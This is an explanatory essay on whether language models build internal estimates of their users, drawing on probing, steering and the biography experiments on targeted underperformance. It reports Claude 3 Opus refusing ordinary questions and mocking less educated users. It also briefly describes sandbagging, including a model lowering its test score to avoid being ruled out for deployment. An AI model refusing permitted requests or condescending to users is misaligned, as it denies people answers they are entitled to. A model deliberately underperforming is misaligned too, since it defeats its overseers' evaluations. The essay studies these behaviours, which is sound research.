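# Language models' internal models of users, and whether they amount to judgments of competence

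## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting how it will continue, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their answers depend partly on who seems to be asking. A user who appears to have little schooling, or who writes halting English, can get a wrong answer, or none, to a question that the same chatbot answers correctly for someone else. Researchers have looked inside the models and found signs of a "user model", which is information about the person in the conversation, such as age, education or intent. "Estimate" is a neutral word for this information. It is a stronger claim to say that theLLM is judging the user's competence, and stronger still to say that the chatbot is condescending when it acts on the information.

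A refusal from 2024 shows why anyone would make those claims. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies of users before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers. One model told a user that it could not give a confident answer "based on the background you shared". It said the terminology was technical and seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It ended, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." The researchers had instructed the model to reply only with one of the choices. They do not state which question it refused, but they report that it knew the answer and gave it to other users. MIT News' *Study*, the university's own account of the work, identifies the model as Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic, which made the model, has since released several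 newer generations.

The mention of a village fits a biography in the paper's appendix. In it, a man named Alexei, from a small village in Russia, writes that there was "not much school there, so book learning not my strong". He fishes, repairs old cars and hopes to see big cities one day.

Most people would hear a low opinion of Alexei in the reply. It withholds the answer because of Alexei himself and mentions no danger in the question or gap in the science. People ask about terms they don't know, so his lack of experience would ordinarily be a reason to explain. It is a reason to refuse only if we also assume something else, for instance that he could not follow the answer or could not be trusted with a doubtful one. Readers easily make that assumption because people treat each other this way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers perceive non-native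 speakers as less intelligent and less competent, whatever their social status. The kind last sentence of the reply does little to change the impression. If a librarian had said all this just after answering the same question for the previous visitor, we would conclude that she had a low opinion of Alexei.

There are less damning ways to read the reply. Alexei said that book learning was not his strength, and the model may simply be repeating that back to him, though he never said that he could do without an answer. Or the model may have been partly playing the villager, as it does in some of the other replies in the appendix. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." That reply presents the speaker as ignorant, so although it may well mock the user, it need not rest on any estimate of what he can understand. The way a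 chatbot produces text helps explain how it could shift from talking to a villager to talking as one.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

In the first stage, called pre-training, developers train the model to predict how an enormous number of documents continue. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections in its network. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, one is added to the text, and the process repeats.

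To predict text well, a model needs information about the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model cannot continue the story sensibly without keeping track of what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. The same applies to a chat, which the software lays out as a script with parts for the user and the assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next lines. Alexei is therefore another person in a document, which is a good reason to expect a model to form some estimate of him. It is also a reason to expect the model to slip into writing like him, since text in broken English often continues in broken English.

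A language model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The three fairly small models studied in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) have 4,096 of these numbers for each position in the text at each layer of the network. An estimate of a particular user would have to be in the activations, because the model computes new ones for each conversation while its weights stay fixed after training.

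The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers use two tools to study them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the activations. If *h* is the list of numbers, a typical probe computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and researchers fit *w* and *b* on examples until the sum separates, say, conversations with more and less educated users. Steering changes the activations. The researcher replaces *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is a direction associated with some attribute and *α* sets the strength, and then checks whether the answers change. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but showing that it affects what the model writes requires an intervention such as steering.

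A language model can form an estimate of its user long before the estimate shows in its text, and the estimate can come from faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a second model to turn Claude's activations into English descriptions. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that Claude took the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian, well before the first Russian word appeared. The team then found training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. The descriptions often contain invented details, so these examples are better evidence than the descriptions that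 led to them.

### How human ratings shape the assistant

Prediction alone does not produce a polite and helpful chatbot, so developers add a further stage called post-training. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding outputs that fit human preferences and penalising those that do not. People compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. These rankings become the training signal, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, and the raters' instructions influence which replies they favour. Developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings, so that it can score many more replies than people could read. This process produces what might be called the assistant character, a persona with a name and a manner, which Marks and colleagues distinguish from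 the model that generates its text.

Raters see a model's replies but not what produced them. Someone who approves of a careful-sounding refusal rewards whatever lay behind it, which might be real uncertainty, a general caution about misinformation or a low estimate of the person asking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that ratings contributed to the village refusal, because training may discourage a model from answering a user whom the answer might misinform. They also draw on an earlier suggestion by Ethan Perez and colleagues that raters with little expertise in a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model that learns from such ratings may come to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. It would then be agreeing with people's mistakes, without necessarily judging their abilities. Both ideas are conjectures, since the experiments compared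 finished models and could not separate the effect of ratings from that of biases in the training text, which the researchers also suspect.

Whichever explanation is right, the result has been called targeted underperformance, meaning that the model answers the same questions less accurately or refuses them more often for some kinds of user.

### What paternalism is

To withhold an answer for fear of misleading someone looks like paternalism, roughly the limiting of a person's choices or information for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if

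- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does it without Y's consent;
- X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

One of Dworkin's clear cases of interference is withholding information that a person has a right to have. A standard example is a doctor who conceals a diagnosis from a patient.

Alexei did not consent to the refusal, since he had asked for an answer. Whether the refusal interferes with his autonomy is less certain, because he can look elsewhere and it is debatable whether anyone has a right to an answer from a chatbot. The condition about belief is the hardest to assess. The reply gives a protective reason, but a reply can contain a reason that had no part in producing it. Under Dworkin's definition, nobody can call the refusal fully paternalistic without first deciding whether the model believes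 anything about Alexei's welfare.

Another account depends less on what the paternalist thinks. Nicolas Cornell, whose theory is the subject of *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, counts actions as paternalistic "when they express the idea that the actor knows better" about something that is normally within the other person's control. This view judges an act by what it conveys, so the refusal might be paternalistic whatever went on inside the model. The view also fits the experience of people who are treated paternalistically. Fox (2019) asks why paternalism can feel so insulting even when the motive is benevolent, and looks for the answer in the sting of disrespect.

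Paternalism and condescension can each occur without the other. A husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife may think no less of her. A chatbot that gives Alexei the correct answer in a mock-Russian accent does not interfere with anything, but few people would call it respectful. Condescension therefore needs its own account. It is roughly treating someone as less able or lower in standing from a position of assumed superiority.

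### The argument in seven steps

It takes seven steps to get from the village refusal to the conclusion that the system itself holds a condescending attitude:

1. Language models answer some users worse than others.
2. They carry a representation of the user.
3. This representation forms in ordinary conversation and drives the answer.
4. Its content is the user's competence.
5. The model believes it, in some defensible sense.
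6. Acting on such a belief is condescending.
7. The attitude is the system's own.

The refusal is direct evidence only for step 1. The later steps concern what happened between the prompt and the reply, or what to call it. Any step could be the weak one, and what would remain of the charge depends a good deal on which one it is.

Models that answered everyone equally well might still have a low estimate of Alexei, just as a tactful official can privately think little of an applicant and serve him properly. There might then be an attitude towards Alexei, but he would have no worse treatment to complain of. This may be true of newer models, which could have stopped giving some users worse answers but kept the low estimates.

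The worse answers might also be real but not caused by a user model. Odd spelling and clumsy grammar could lead a network directly to a weaker continuation. The harm to Alexei would be the same, but an opinion of him would not explain it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that an open model does have a user model, because probes could read attributes such as education from its activations. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a wording baseline, which predicts from the words and letter patterns alone, does about as well on the same attributes. This removes one piece of evidence for a user model but does not show that the model lacks one.

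A model might also represent a user's traits without the representation affecting its answers. Or the representation might affect answers only when a researcher puts an explicit biography in the prompt, and not when an ordinary user reveals a hint or two. In either case, privacy would still be a worry, since anyone with access to the activations could read personal traits from them, but the representation would not explain the bad answers people get in everyday use. Holmov and colleagues, who worked partly with real conversations, found that changing the intent a model infers can change whether it refuses, even when the request stays the same.

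Intent is different from competence, though. One of the villagers in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked what type of bomb puts a larger share of its output into heat. The model declined to discuss weapons and offered to chat about fishing and folk music, but when the same question came without a biography, it answered "nuclear". The refusal looks at least as much like suspicion of the user's intent as like a low estimate of ability. A model might also estimate only what a user knows. A doctor who explains the word "idiopathic" because she guesses that her patient has never met it is estimating his knowledge. She would be judging his competence if she decided that he was unfit to hear the diagnosis. If models estimate only knowledge, nationality or intent, users may still have a strong complaint about stereotyping, but they could not say that the model had judged them incapable.

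Even if a model represents a user's competence, that representation might not be a belief. To continue a novel about a snobbish aunt, a model has to keep track of what she thinks of the servants, and no one infers that the model agrees with her. Holmov and colleagues use the word "beliefs" for the probabilities that a model assigns to multiple-choice answers about its user, but whether these are beliefs in any fuller sense is a philosophical question. If they are not, developers could still measure and correct the internal state. The model would not count as paternalistic under Dworkin's definition, which requires a belief, but it might under Cornell's.

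Measuring a model's activations cannot settle whether acting on a belief about someone's competence is condescending. Teachers form views of what their pupils can manage and act on them, mostly without condescension. Even if the model is likewise not condescending, its low estimate of Alexei could be false and its refusal unfair, and both would be worth fixing for those reasons.

Finally, the condescension might be real but belong to someone other than the model. It could belong to the company, the raters who rewarded cautious refusals, or the many writers whose views of villagers ended up in the training text. It could also belong to the assistant character. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute beliefs and values to the character, and allow that attributing them to the model may be "fraught". If they are right, the low opinion of Alexei could belong to the character, somewhat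 as the aunt's opinions belong to her and not to the novelist.

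## Worse answers for users who seem less educated or less fluent

The first step of the argument, targeted underperformance, is a claim only about how models behave. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that a model gave more wrong answers to users introduced as "very uneducated" than to those introduced as "very educated", an effect they called "sandbagging".

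Most researchers now use "sandbagging" to mean that a model hides what it can do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines it as a tendency to strategically understate one's abilities when this may serve one's interests. In one such experiment, a model's score fell after it read in its instructions that scoring above 50% would rule out its deployment. Sandbagging in this newer sense depends on what the model stands to gain, not on who is asking.

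Perez and colleagues took their questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans with 817 questions in 38 categories, built around popular misconceptions. One question is what colour Greek and Roman statues were when they were new. They were painted, though many people would say white. This focus on misconceptions makes the test a natural place to look for answers that pander to the uninformed. But Perez and colleagues did not report how the models did with no biography, so the difference could have come from worse answers for one group or from better answers for the other. Outsiders could not check the result because the models were not public.

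### The biography experiment

Poole-Dayan and colleagues added the missing control by also asking the same questions without a biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on all of TruthfulQA and on 1,000 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Their four main biographies combine two levels of schooling with two levels of English. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist in Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai, writes that her English is "not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy comes from a small town in Texas and "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei is the Russian villager from the refusal described earlier.

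The researchers scored each reply as correct, incorrect or refused, and counted it as refused if it picked none of the options. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model got right, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does.

On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated users and the non-native speakers than in the control. The threshold was p < 0.05, meaning a gap this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the biography made no difference. The results were weaker on the science questions. Claude's accuracy fell clearly for both less educated users (p < 0.01). Llama 3's fell too, but the drop was significant only for Alexei, and only at a looser threshold of 0.1. GPT-4's slight drops were not significant. MIT News described significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions, which this experiment's results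 don't fully support.

A smaller experiment in the appendix better isolates the effect of education. The researchers wrote one pair of biographies for an American and one for an Iranian. Within each pair, the hobbies are identical, the language is very similar, and only the education differs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
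|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's results fit this claim well. Its score on science questions fell 26 points relative to the control when the user was described as a less educated Iranian, but less than one point when the user was an Iranian with the same hobbies and more education. GPT-4 shows no significant difference anywhere. Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by at least eleven points, and it did worse with the educated American than with the uneducated one. On TruthfulQA, three of the four biographies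 significantly improved its score. A long, irrelevant introduction may simply distract a small model, in which case a comparison with the control overstates the effect of the user's education.

However, a different set of six less educated users, from the United States, Iran and China, did lower GPT-4's scores on SciQ. It lost two to three points with each user, and all six drops were significant. So the result for a single model can depend on how the researchers worded a biography.

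### Refusals and condescending language

Claude refused 3.61% of questions in the control and 10.9% when the user was foreign and had little education. The other two models refused less than 2% in either case. The rise in Claude's refusals required both traits, since it refused only 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners.

The extra refusals clustered around nuclear power, weapons, drugs, anatomy, women's health, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of the refused questions were ordinary. When asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude objected that this was "not related to the topics you mentioned", such as fishing and cars, and suggested a doctor. It seems to have treated the biography as a list of permitted subjects, which is silly but doesn't clearly show a low opinion of the user.

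Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the models' refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education. If the 43.74% rate held for this group, about one in twenty of their questions would have received such a refusal (0.4374 × 10.9% ≈ 4.8%).

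The researchers themselves classified the replies, and the category's boundaries are unclear. Some of the mocking replies in their appendix answer the question. One reply to Alexei includes "Bar graph is right answer" and ends with "Hope this help, my friend!" Such mimicry may be role-play as much as contempt. Unlike a refusal, the reply gives Alexei the answer.

### How far the result carries

Poole-Dayan and colleagues first released the paper in 2024 and presented it in January 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference. All three models were old by then. The researchers concede that the biographies are a weakness. A language model wrote most of them, and language models tend to caricature the people they imitate. Few users begin a chat by saying that they are not good at book learning. The researchers respond that chatbots with a memory now carry personal details from one conversation into the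 next, so a model may well have such facts in front of it. Still, the prompt stated the user's schooling and origin, so the model did not have to infer them.

An attempt to reproduce sandbagging on other questions failed. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, on 750 hand-checked reasoning problems. They presented the user as either Dr Linda Johnson, a molecular biologist, or Leroy Jackson of Memphis, who left school after third grade and likes barbecue and blues. Average accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, and was 0.1% higher for Jackson than for Johnson. Llama 3 8B answered one of Jackson's questions correctly in the voice of "a simple fella from Memphis".

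The two studies are compatible. Vaugrante and colleagues tested reasoning rather than popular misconceptions, and Leroy is an American who writes fluent English. Claude scored about four points lower for the comparable user in the matched biographies, a drop that could easily disappear in an average over six models. Vaugrante and colleagues' result does rule out a general rule that models do worse for anyone who admits to little schooling.

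The effect can also be reversed. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions of drug side effects with 25 social profiles in the prompt. A medical version of Llama 3 8B was more accurate for people with less education or unstable housing than for postgraduates.

### When only the wording changes

Outside experiments, users mostly reveal their schooling or first language through the way they write. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) imitated this by having a language model rewrite test questions as 1,200 imaginary people might write them. They made twelve versions of each of 100 characters by adding an attribute, such as "elderly", "less than high school-educated" or a native language. The rewriter had to keep all the information and avoid grammatical errors, and an automatic check removed any rewritten question that no longer contained the answer.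 The ten models tested, all open-weight (anyone can download them), received the rewritten questions but not the descriptions of the people.

Fourteen of the imaginary people were in the bottom quarter on all three tests for at least six of the ten models. Nine of the fourteen were "less than high school-educated", compared with one in twelve of the whole group. Qwen-3-32B, one of the models, answered 78% of common-sense questions correctly in the best-performing styles and 73% in the worst. On programming problems, the figures were 18% and 12%. Sorting styles by their results will always produce some gap, so it is better evidence that the same people were repeatedly at the bottom.

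The styles that models handled worst had simple sentences, a middle-school reading level and many words expressing uncertainty, while the best sounded academic. The characters show how a language model imitates the writing of a person with little schooling, and that other models handle this kind of writing badly. Truong and colleagues warn that the characters do not show how real groups write.

The effect was smaller with real writers. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 people for the same set of tasks. On questions with an objectively right answer, GPT-4o was correct 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and the gap for each of the other four models was no more than about a point. The models did better with non-native speakers' prompts when judging food reviews and on writing tasks overall.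 But most of the non-native speakers had advanced English, so the study provides little evidence about people who write like Alexei.

The same researchers then told the models whether each writer was a native English speaker, sometimes falsely. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 87% on non-native speakers' prompts when they were labelled native and 63% when they were labelled correctly. It also scored 63% on native speakers' prompts labelled non-native. The label therefore affected Sonnet's accuracy far more than the writer's English did, partly because Sonnet answered some users labelled non-native in Spanish, French or Indonesian. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku also lost accuracy, partly because it explained the options instead of just choosing one. A learner of English might have preferred the explanation, but the scoring counted any reply that mentioned both options as wrong.

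The most recent of these tests, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026), started with requests that people had typed to chatbots, mostly for help with writing. A model produced the imperfect English by translating Chinese requests at set levels of fluency, from 1 to 4, on five scales including content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The team ran 5,000 of these prompts through 34 open-weight models, and another model graded the replies out of five.

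A one-point rise on a fluency scale was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. On the most influential scale, the difference in quality between the lowest and highest fluency is therefore about the same as that from a hundredfold difference in model size. The models' replies mirrored users' poor organisation and limited vocabulary, though not their misspellings. This disadvantages people who want help with an email because their English is weak.

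The grading was only moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.55 between the grader's scores and those of two people. A more basic problem with reading this as unfair treatment is that a prompt at the lowest level for content is vague by definition, and anyone would answer a vague request less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that content and mechanics matter most because they affect how clear a request is.

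The tone of answers can suffer as well as their accuracy. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 letters and messages by speakers of ten varieties of English, with no description of the writer. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies. They rated replies to varieties such as Jamaican, Nigerian or Singaporean English as 15% more condescending and 25% more demeaning than replies to standard American and British English, but also about 10% more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with the other ratings. Since each group rated replies to its own variety, some of the difference may come from the raters. But the finding shows that people can feel talked down to by a chatbot even when their writing is its only information about them.

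*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how two open-weight models respond to signs of a user's race or nationality. The models refused more often when the user stated an identity, but not when dialect alone suggested one.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the biography experiment on today's leading chatbots, so it is unknown whether the best current models still give someone like Alexei worse answers. The evidence for step 1 is strong for Claude 3 Opus and patchy for other models of its time. For open-weight models up to 2026, the evidence is good only on the effect of how people write.

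### What might cause the gap

Researchers have proposed several explanations for targeted underperformance. The table lists four, along with what each predicts and what the model would need to detect about the user.

| Proposed cause | Where worse answers should appear | What the model must pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of texts in which naive questions get poor answers | On popular misconceptions, even before post-training | What kind of text this is |
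| Ratings that reward familiar errors | On popular misconceptions, mainly after post-training | What the user probably believes |
| Learned social bias | For members of stereotyped groups, whatever the question | The user's group, perhaps with a low opinion attached |
| Caution about misleading people | In refusals more than in errors | That the user could not check or handle the answer |

Imitation is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions. On many web pages, a badly informed question gets a badly informed reply, and a model that continues such a page the same way has predicted it well. In the original tests for *TruthfulQA*, the best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. This would be expected if models that are better at predicting text are also better at reproducing popular errors.

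The errors in the biography experiment partly fit this. TruthfulQA contains 437 questions aimed at models' known weaknesses and 380 others. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users on the first group but not on the second. If the models were simply giving these users less careful answers, they should have done worse on both. Dr Patel is an exception, because GPT-4 did significantly worse for her only on the 380 others, but she is highly educated and her case may be different. Claude's results show no such split.

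A model trained on ratings that reward agreement with people would show much the same pattern of errors. This tendency to agree is well documented. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, was up to 15 points less accurate when a student mentioned a wrong answer, and more accurate by almost as much when the student mentioned the right one. But Alexei's biography contains no opinion about statues or inflation, so to agree with him, a model would have to guess his beliefs from his schooling. That guess would be an estimate of what he knows, not of what he could understand.

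Running the same biographies through a model before and after post-training could show whether the worse answers come from imitating training text or from human ratings. If the gap already exists before post-training, the raters did not create it. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Neither explanation accounts for all of Claude's behaviour. On TruthfulQA, it did significantly worse than in the control for highly educated Iranian users and significantly better for highly educated Chinese users. It also did worse on average for women than for men, although the researchers had changed only the name. Learned social bias can explain these differences, whereas lack of schooling cannot. The bias might include a negative judgment of the group or might be a looser association. For example, "Iran" and "nuclear" often occur together in news reports about weapons, so a model could learn to respond cautiously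 to the combination without making any judgment about the user's intelligence.

Unclear writing, rather than these explanations, may account for much of the difference in the tests that changed only the wording. But it cannot explain the results of the biography experiment, in which every user asked the same question in the same words.

The fourth explanation, caution, most resembles a judgment of competence. A model that withholds an answer because a particular user might be misled has to estimate, in some form, how well that user could check or cope with the answer. Unlike imitation and flattery, caution also explains the refusals, and it is the stated reason in the village refusal.

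But if Claude had been refusing people because they seemed unable to cope with an answer, it should also have refused Jimmy, who is as unschooled as Alexei. Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than it refused users with no biography. Perhaps it took Alexei's halting English as a further sign that he would not understand. The list of topics, like the question about the bomb, suggests that suspicion was at least part of the reason. But suspicion does not explain Claude's response to the question about ovulation, and neither suspicion nor doubt about the user's ability explains the replies in which Claude played the villager.

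## Whether a model represents the user or only the user's words

A low opinion of Alexei can explain Claude's refusals only if Claude carried some information about Alexei. Step 2 of the argument is that language models carry information about their users. Researchers who make this claim can mean at least three things: that a probe can decode an attribute, such as education, from the model's activations; that the model uses the attribute when it writes an answer; or that the information is about the person, rather than only about the text the person typed.

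A model may not use information that a probe can decode from its activations. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B lists of fictional characters, each with a description that implied a trait such as patience or honesty. While the model was reading about one character, a probe could recover the previous character's trait from the same activations. The model used this copy of the trait for some purposes, such as working out which character came after which. But to answer a question like "Is anyone in the story tall?", it relied on the activations at the tall character's own description and did not use the copy, although the copy contained the answer.

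Information can also affect an answer without being about the user. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) describe a probe that classed the sender of the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy. They ask whether such a probe captures "the attributes of users or merely the attributes of their words". The name "Rolls-Royce" often appears in text about rich people, so the activations may reflect the name and its associations. A probe could learn to detect these even if the model had no representation of the user.

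A chatbot's replies don't settle the matter either. Portuguese speakers often have to choose a masculine or feminine form for the person they are addressing. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a conversation in which ChatGPT used masculine forms, even while helping the user choose clothes for a formal event, and changed to feminine ones when the user mentioned a dress. They suspect that a gender feature inside the model switched value. But they also say the training data would lead any capable language model to change forms in this way, and they call the opposite view, that language models are just a haphazard collection of statistics, "certainly plausible".

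### Reading attributes from role-played conversations

The best-known evidence for a user model is the 2024 dashboard paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, and tried to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its activations.

Training a probe requires conversations with users whose attributes are known, and few public conversations record the user's schooling. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. Education had three levels: some schooling, high school, and college or more. GPT-4 could not reliably classify users' education from these conversations, which casts doubt on the data for the attribute most relevant to a charge of condescension.

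The researchers then ran each conversation through Llama-2-Chat, added the start of a sentence ("I think the education level of this user is"), and recorded the activations at the end of it. For each level of education, a logistic probe turns these activations into a probability:

*p = σ(w·h + b)*, where *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

The weighted sum *w·h + b* can be any number, and *σ* maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2.75 gives 0.94, and a sum of −2.75 gives 0.06. On conversations not used in training, the probes identified the correct category 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

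The added sentence makes this result harder to interpret. A model that is about to complete "the education level of this user is" has to predict a word for a level of education. The result shows that the model can produce an estimate when prompted, but it may not have formed one before reading that sentence. The team also trained "control probes" on the activations at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added. Those activations are closer to what the model has available when it starts to reply. The control probes were right 91% to 96% of the time.

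### Changing the estimate

The researchers also used the control probes to steer the model, since moving the activations along the weights *w* for a category raises the probe's sum for that category. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, steered the model towards different kinds of user, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers had changed as intended. GPT-4 judged that they had for 28 to 30 of the 30 questions, depending on the attribute.

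In one of the questions, a user in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii for a vacation. With socioeconomic status set to "middle", the chatbot replied that many airlines offered "direct or connecting flights". With the status set to "low", it replied that "unfortunately" there were no direct flights, and suggested connections through cities such as Los Angeles. The replies contradict each other, so steering changed the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. A user who got the second reply would have no reason to suspect that a different estimate of their income would have produced the first.

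The team then built a dashboard that displayed the four estimates beside the chat and let people change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the estimates were right 78% of the time, well below the probes' accuracy on role-played conversations. The lower figure is more informative about everyday use, because these people weren't writing their messages to reveal their age or schooling. The estimates were more accurate for men than for women.

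Participants were surprised that a chatbot might have such estimates, and Viégas and Wattenberg report that five felt some discomfort. One said, "There's an uncomfortable element to think that AI is analyzing who I am". Another preferred to see and adjust the user model if it was going to be there anyway. Participants also enjoyed testing the system and found their own examples of bias. Because the display presented the numbers as a model of the user, their unease is weak evidence of what the numbers measured.

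None of the four estimates was about ability, but Viégas and Wattenberg also consider a coding assistant's estimate of a programmer's skill. They expect that some programmers would find seeing this estimate reassuring and that others would be insulted, even if it was accurate. They also suggest that if researchers ever find a feature for a negative judgment of the user, the dashboard should highlight it, much as a car has a warning light for low fuel.

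### What the words alone can predict

The probes' high accuracy looks less impressive when compared with that of classifiers that have no access to the model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg trained such classifiers on the same role-played conversations to get a wording baseline for each attribute. The classifiers used only the frequencies of words, pairs of words, and strings of two to four characters, with more weight on the rarer ones.

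A wording baseline is needed because activations are computed from the text and cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. A probe may predict education from the activations because the model has inferred something about the user, or only because the activations preserve the words. The table compares the share of correct predictions for each method.

| Attribute | Most common category | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Probe with added sentence | Control probe |
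|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every probe with the added sentence falls within the baseline's margin of error, and every control probe scores lower than the baseline.

Education shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Someone who always guessed the most common level would be right 33% of the time. Compared with that, the probe's 96% is excellent, since it covers (0.96 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 94%, of the distance to a perfect score. Garg starts from the wording baseline instead:

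*U = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)*

A score of 1 would mean that the probe was perfect, and 0 that it did no better than the words alone. With a baseline of 0.97, the probe could gain at most 0.03, and it does about 0.01 worse. Calculated from the unrounded figures, *U* is −0.24 for this probe and −1.17 for the control probe. These values look large mainly because the divisor, about 0.03, is so small. In test sets of this size, one percentage point is only six to nine conversations, so the word counts and the probe with the added sentence probably did about equally well.

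The baseline for education was just as accurate when Garg used only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues were in what the simulated user wrote. Some of them were probably habits of the program playing the user. Baselines trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Garg couldn't run this test for education because all the released education conversations came from GPT-3.5. Such habits might explain why simple word counts succeeded at a task that was difficult for GPT-4. A classifier trained on many labelled examples can learn how GPT-3.5 plays a user with little schooling, even if no reader would recognise the signs.

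Probes can do better than a baseline that uses only the words. Garg also looked at earlier probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a statement is true. Those researchers trained the probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The baseline was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, because word patterns from statements about numbers don't help in judging a translation. The probes were right 97% of the time, so they must have drawn on information in the model beyond those word patterns.

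Garg does not conclude that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. The role-played conversations were meant to reveal each attribute, so a probe would probably score well on them whether or not the model had one. He suggests testing on conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away. Some clue would have to remain, or the model could not infer the attribute either. Ideally, the probe could not have learned the clue's meaning from its own training examples, as in the translation test.

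### What steering still supports

Garg's argument applies to the accuracy of probes, not to the steering results. In the Hawaii example, the user's words were the same both times, so the change to the activations must have made the chatbot deny that direct flights exist. A classifier that counts words could predict a user's income, but word counts can't explain this change in the answer. The steering results are therefore good evidence that Llama-2-Chat has internal directions that affect its advice as an estimate of the user would.

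The steering results are weaker evidence that the model makes such estimates by itself. The researchers chose both the direction and the strength of the steering, and an ordinary message might change the activations much less. It is also uncertain what the directions encode. If steering towards "some schooling" only made the chatbot use shorter words, a grader might well count that as a success, even though the direction could represent a simple writing style rather than a person with little education.

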